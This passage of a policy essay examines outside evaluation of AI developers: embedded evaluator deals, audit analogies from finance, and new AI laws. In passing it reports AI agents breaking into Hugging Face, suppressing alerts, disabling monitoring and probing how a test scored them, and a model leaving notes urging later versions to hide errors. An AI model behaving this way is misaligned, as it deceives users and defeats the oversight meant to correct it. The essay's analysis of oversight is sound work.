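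At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At Levels 3 and 4, the auditor has to trust the company even less, and at Level 4 could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so no current evaluator can promise that a developer hasn't hidden something important.

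An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This may include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company can show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts, so that a developer can't choose whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms.

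### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, which helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

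More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and to take no payment that depends on their findings. A firm that sells advice on adopting AI could easily fail the first condition.

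Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly, so the developer both chooses and pays its evaluator, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The comparison is a little unfair, since Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client and nobody has accused it of inventing results. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives the evaluator more independence. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture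 because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly disagree with those redactions. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

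Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. When an evaluator in that tier publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval to publish.

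David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, none of its money comes from AI companies or their executives. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators and developers can still share friends and assumptions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, but it is hard to find evaluators with both in such a small field.

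Embedding could also make evaluators more lenient. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. Research on bank regulation suggests that supervisors who are close to a bank allow it more discretion, so embedded evaluators could come to favour the company over time. Rotating them would help, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

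### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work secretly against its developer's intentions. Apollo has reason to look, because OpenAI had already reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether it would show in a model's reasoning.

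METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for what it does. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will analyse models during training.

The comparison below draws mainly on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Terms marked "unclear" may be in contracts that the parties haven't described in detail.

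| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Code, training data and intermediate versions, for agreed models and periods | Intermediate versions, training records and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected internal tests and transcripts | "Deep access" to models and systems |
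| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects | Researchers and engineers, limits unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information | Unclear | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information | Unclear |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI pays for computing | Unclear |

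Apollo is sending six people. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, although readers may still be unable to check the evidence.

Goodfire's role is closer to internal verification than to external evaluation. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This kind of help may well make the models safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent check.

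### Arguments over OpenAI's limits

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Transluce says the same of its own arrangement, which it calls a first step. It expects broader and deeper access to follow the pilot in early 2027. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's pledge.

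According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells an NPR report, OpenAI says in its defence that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The point about standards is largely true, and Anthropic also made it in September. Developers also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals, which is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several competitors.

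The critics object most strongly to the limits on contact with staff. Evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list. They can ask to speak to someone else, but OpenAI's management must then be involved. They also cannot read the company's internal chat, where employees may mention problems that are never recorded in formal documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, considers the access very narrow. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, says the company is treating auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks.

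Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can approve the individual members of some evaluation teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI can approve Transluce's team members. OpenAI screens them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models, but Transluce would be better protected if OpenAI had to give a reason for each rejection.

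Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for some of these limits, such as keeping laptops on the premises or restricting who sees a model's design. It is a weaker reason to control which employees an evaluator may meet, since someone who has already read the source code will probably learn few extra secrets from talking to an engineer. Anthropic has just as much to protect, and it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. It is too early to tell whether secrets stay safe under that arrangement.

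### Six days on site after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. A few days can therefore be enough to establish the scale of a known incident if the system kept good records, and to reveal facts the developer might not have published on its own.

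The investigators could not have read all of it in the time they had. One person spending a minute on each message or file, eight hours a day, would need 146 days to read 70,000. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Errors in the summaries could easily carry through to the conclusions, especially those about motive, which depend more on interpretation than a count of agents does. In a longer investigation, people could reread a random sample of the records and publish how often the AI analysis had been wrong.

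A short visit is also poor evidence about anything the investigators didn't look for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, and an investigation of one incident couldn't confirm or refute it.

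In a separate review between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff, and found flaws that OpenAI's own checks had apparently missed.

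OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redacted material independently. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. A contract can easily provide for the evaluators to return and check whether the developer has repaired the control as well as the particular flaw.

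### The dismissal of three employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denies sharing any.

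OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed with the letter's recommendation to keep working with outside assessors.

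Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone might break an information policy in conversations they considered part of their job. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but without the details, other employees are left unsure what they may say to an evaluator.

The three fired employees warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow, so the evaluator hears less about weak tests and overruled objections. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month,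 although its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

Developers can reduce uncertainty by writing down, before the work begins, what staff may discuss with each evaluator. They should not punish staff for honestly answering an authorised evaluator's question, even if the staff misjudge what is confidential. If a developer thinks someone has broken the rules, it should give that person the allegation in writing and have internal audit or a board committee review it before any dismissal. It should also tell the evaluator promptly when it removes the evaluator's main contact.

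Private interviews with employees would help too. METR asked for them in a proposal to developers in October, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access. But privacy can be difficult to protect. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This stops one person's mistaken impression from being published as fact. However, asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal who made it, because OpenAI selected the few people Apollo could have spoken to. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

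### Reviewing the developer's own tests and publishing what they missed

An outside evaluator can examine a developer's own tests and report that one has disappeared or become too easy, much as the Navy's auditors assess how well shipyards check themselves. Staff then have less to gain from relying on the evaluator's work, because the evaluator can also find any slackening in their own.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does this most directly, because it covers the company's internal tests. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce also expects to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. In its first assessment, METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves.

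METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a survey of how staff use the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. METR (2026) could therefore judge the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them, which gives outside readers some assurance about the redacted text.

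Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about any such model, which is a serious restriction. If OpenAI's tests missed a dangerous fault in one, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee about access or redactions. The findings can still put pressure on managers, as the private grades at nuclear plants do, but only if the directors act on them.

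A better contract term would let the evaluator state, for every serious fault, whether the developer had already found it, had tested for it but missed it, or had never tested for it. This would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. The evaluator could make the statement with confidence if the developer had sealed a record of its internal results beforehand. The developer might reasonably ask for a delay while it repairs a fault that criminals could exploit, and the contract should limit how long that delay can last.

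Before anyone knows what the developer's tests and records contain, the contract should settle which of them the evaluator may see, so that the developer can't withhold its weakest tests. The contract should also let the evaluator publish a list of refused requests. Transluce has that right in its pilot with OpenAI, which decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

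## Writing laws and standards that do not let an audit replace internal checks

A law can impose the same terms on every developer, including those that would refuse them in a contract. But if lawmakers choose the terms badly, they can weaken internal checking across a whole industry. Finance has examples of both good and bad rules. One American rule stops managers from relying on their auditor, while some older rules gave banks less reason to analyse what they bought.

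### Why managers can't count the auditor's work

When managers and auditors both report on a company's financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they examine many of the same controls, so managers could save money by letting the auditor do the testing and then signing the result.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, accepted in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), that managers and auditors need to coordinate, but warned that management "cannot delegate its responsibility to assess its internal controls" to the auditor. A footnote adds that managers can't make the auditor's tests their own by accepting responsibility for them. Managers also need evidence from actual tests, since asking staff whether a control works is generally not enough.

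Auditors enforce the rule under standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, *AS 2201*, requires an auditor to obtain a written statement from managers that they did not use the auditor's procedures as part of the basis for their own assessment. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

The rule exists to protect the auditor's independence. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) includes among the basic principles of independence that auditors can't act as management or audit their own work. If managers adopted the auditor's tests, the auditor would be judging its own tests. Preserving managers' own checks may have been a secondary aim, but the rule serves it well because managers who can't use the auditor's tests have to do their own testing.

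The rules also give managers a reason to find a fault early rather than leave it for the auditor. Under the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), managers who find and repair a material weakness before the financial year ends can still report that their controls are effective. If the weakness remains at the end of the year, they must disclose it and can't call the controls effective. When an auditor catches a material misstatement that the company's controls would have missed, the PCAOB's standard treats that as a sign of a material weakness. In the earlier illustration of a developer and an outsider, this amounts to a high K, the developer's loss when an outsider finds a fault.

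In 2005 the SEC's staff heard that this had made managers reluctant to ask auditors technical questions or show them early drafts of the accounts, in case the auditor counted a mistake as a weakness. The staff replied that an error in a draft is not in itself a weakness, and that auditors should ask whether the company's process was deficient. AI developers might similarly avoid showing evaluators an unfinished model, so a law that penalises missed faults should apply only once the developer has declared its own testing complete.

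The staff also heard that some companies' first assessments had become mechanical box-ticking. The 2007 guidance therefore let managers concentrate on the largest risks and test differently from the auditor. The freedom to test differently is valuable for AI too, because two teams that use different methods are less likely to miss the same problems. The evidence on company accounts leans towards the view that external audits and internal checks complement each other, but no study has isolated the effect of the rule against managers using the auditor's work.

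### Credit ratings written into law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The seller of a bond usually pays for the rating. American regulators wrote ratings into many of their rules, including those on bank capital.

Under rules from 2001, a bank that held $100 million of mortgage-backed securities with the top rating, AAA, needed about $1.6 million of capital for them. For the same amount rated BBB, it needed about $8 million. If the bank's own analysts thought an AAA security deserved only BBB, their analysis could still save the bank from a bad purchase, but it did not change the capital requirement. In 2007 and 2008 many AAA mortgage securities turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

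The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators, finance ministries and central banks from the major economies, published principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings in October 2010. It asked governments to remove or replace ratings in laws and standards wherever a suitable alternative existed, and asked banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of following ratings mechanically. Firms could still use ratings as one input, and the Board expected more analysis from large banks than from small investors. It was also worried that a single downgrade could cause sudden mass selling by forcing every holder of a bond to react at once.

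Three months earlier, the US Congress had told federal agencies, in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, to find where their rules relied on credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. Since 2013, national banks have had to decide for themselves whether a bond's issuer has a low risk of default and is likely to repay in full and on time. They can consider ratings but can't rely on them alone. The SEC removed ratings from its main rule on money market funds in 2015.

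These reforms changed the rules, but it is much less clear how much they changed the analysis. Ratings remain common in private contracts and investment mandates, which the reforms didn't rewrite. Removing ratings can also mean replacing one outsider with another. American insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses instead.

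Relying entirely on a firm's own estimates is no better, as the German banks that under-reported their risks showed. The lesson for AI is that neither the law nor a developer's own release criteria should let an evaluator's pass settle whether a model is safe to release. The developer should have to defend its own conclusion, and someone else should check how it reached that conclusion.

### Legal protection for firms that pass

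Some laws protect companies from lawsuits over products that an outside body has approved. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients can't bring most state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that has passed the federal regulator's most demanding review. Lawmakers could offer similar protection to AI developers that pass an audit.

The danger is that a protected developer has less to lose from faults that nobody finds. In the earlier illustration, suppose a developer loses 80 whether an outsider finds a fault or nobody does, and the outsider catches half of the faults the developer misses. The developer then finds 80 per cent of faults, and 10 per cent reach the public. If passing the audit halves the developer's loss from faults that nobody finds, the developer will find only 60 per cent, and 20 per cent will reach the public, as many as with no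 audit.

Supporters of legal protection reply that audits cost money and expose secrets, so few firms will volunteer without a reward. An audited developer with some protection may be safer than an unaudited developer with none. In the example, if the developer lost 100 instead of 80 when the outsider found a fault, 15 per cent of faults would reach the public with an audit and protection, compared with 20 per cent without an audit. Protection may also weaken deterrence only slightly if people harmed by AI can rarely prove in court who was responsible.

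This argument is reasonable for voluntary audits, although protection appeals most to the firms with the most to fear from lawsuits. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme similarly attracted the dirtier companies. The argument is much weaker when the law requires audits, because developers then need no reward for taking part.

Lawmakers who still want to offer protection could base it on what the company does itself. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that meets a recognised standard. The company has to prove this in court, and an old certificate from an auditor would not be enough, so it has good reason to keep the programme working and to keep records of it.

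California considered the other approach in a spring 2025 version of its bill SB 813, which would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate in its defence. The 2025 version of another bill, AB 1405, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could improve audits, but it would not have required developers to check anything. Legislators later revised both bills, so these versions are more useful as examples of the choices than as predictions of the final law.

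### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

Signatories must run their own evaluations for each systemic risk, the code's term for dangers that could spread widely, such as help with biological weapons. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already been through the process or has an established record. The second is for a signatory that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In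 that second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Neither exception excuses the developer from its own evaluations, nor should it. But the developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar, and it could satisfy the second exception with a call that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. The Commission could discourage such calls by asking to see the terms and any replies.

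Unusually for an AI rule, the code also calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk management works. This comes close to the three lines model that large companies in other industries use, although the code leaves companies a lot of room to decide how to do it.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House accord

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to enact safety and transparency duties for large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

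These developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks from using models inside the company. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit starts in January 2028 and checks whether developers comply with these framework duties. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent, suitably experienced, and given access to all the materials it needs.

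A compliance audit can still miss weak testing, and so can the yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures. The summaries of the Act also describe no equivalent of the securities rule, so a developer could perhaps write a framework that relies heavily on outside evaluators and then pass an audit for following it. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Readers would learn more if developers also had to list their own tests and any they had dropped.

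The Illinois penalties are small for companies this size. Latham & Watkins put them at up to $1 million, rising to $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than two hours. Under the EU's AI Act, the same developer could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million. In Illinois, a developer may therefore worry less about the fine than about the embarrassment of a bad audit, since the Illinois Act has rules on publishing the results.

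The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would set a harder test than whether a developer followed its framework. Two Republicans and a Democrat were among the members of Congress who introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements, which include risk-management frameworks and independent audits, would depend on a developer's size. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable.

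Competition between licensed verifiers could encourage lenient verdicts, a risk familiar from credit ratings. The rating agencies also competed, had official recognition and were paid by the firms they judged. Under an earlier bipartisan draft described by DLA Piper, developers would have hired their own verifiers. Revoking licences could discourage leniency, but catastrophes are so rare that a poor verifier might keep its licence for years. The government would need a quicker test, such as repeating some of the verifier's work, as the technical agency did in Gujarat.

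Fathom supports the bill but wants to give the government more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." If Fathom is right about this weakness, a developer might lose little when a verifier finds a gap. OpenAI has endorsed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That is encouraging, but a developer has less reason to oppose an audit if the consequences are mild.

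The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of what developers do internally, including checking teams and board committees, but it is only a voluntary promise.

| Rule | Internal checks | What the outsider examines | What the developer loses if an outsider finds a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Compulsory for signatories, for each systemic risk | Mainly the model | Nothing automatic, but the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
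| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory, through the framework | Compliance with the framework duties | A bad audit, and penalties if the fault reveals a violation |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Set by the certifying body | Models and the developer's practices | Possibly its certificate and the legal defence |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | None | No audit required | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Compulsory, through a risk framework | Whether the developer has adequately reduced catastrophic risk | Possibly little until danger is close |
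| White House accord | Promised | Internal controls, with no detailed standard | No legal penalty |

### Adapting the securities rule to AI

Lawmakers could borrow the securities rule almost unchanged. A suitable clause might read: "The developer shall complete and record its own assessment before receiving the evaluator's results, and shall not use those results as a basis for it." A senior manager would confirm compliance in writing, and the auditor would check the dates on the records. The clause would need an exception for tests the developer can't lawfully run.

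The accounting rule about faults that only the auditor catches is harder to apply to AI. Accountants have detailed principles for deciding whether a figure is wrong and what a competent company should have noticed. AI testing has no agreed equivalent, and a creative evaluator with enough time will nearly always find something. Fining a developer for each finding would encourage it to choose less creative evaluators. A better rule would require the developer to publish each serious fault that only an outsider found, and to explain why its own tests missed it and what it has changed. Fines could then apply to developers that skipped a test they had promised to run or hid its result.

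Overlapping laws could weaken such a clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will publish a list of federal requirements, including those for audits, that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own. Developers can then satisfy the state's law by complying with the federal one. Officials compiling the list should also compare the rules on internal checks, since two laws can both require an annual audit but differ on what the company must do beforehand.

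### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far concerns a developer's internal safeguards rather than an audit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on the allegations.

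California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, but according to news accounts, Bonta's case against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He may have chosen these laws because the AI law mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, while a nuisance claim can address the danger itself.

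Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that he also seeks $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents he alleges counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. But courts can count violations differently, as in 2022, when a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one by counting deceptive marketing communications individually.

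The suit also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If this argument succeeds, voluntary commitments such as the White House accord could gain some legal force, because a company that publicly promised an internal checking team and never created one might face a similar claim. Companies might also become more careful about what they promise.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson also pointed to the independent report that OpenAI commissioned and published after the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A court could reasonably count that report in OpenAI's favour when deciding what the company must do next. The report is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate in July, because OpenAI brought in the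 outsiders after the attack.

The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Using such admissions is fair, but if they regularly lead to lawsuits, developers may investigate less thoroughly or keep fewer records. Treating a company leniently when it withholds records would be worse, though, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents.

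An AI law could follow the US Environmental Protection Agency's example and reduce penalties for faults that a developer reports promptly and completely, while keeping the full penalty for faults it conceals. The reduction should not cover harm a fault has already done to others, since Hugging Face's losses were the same regardless of who discovered the cause.
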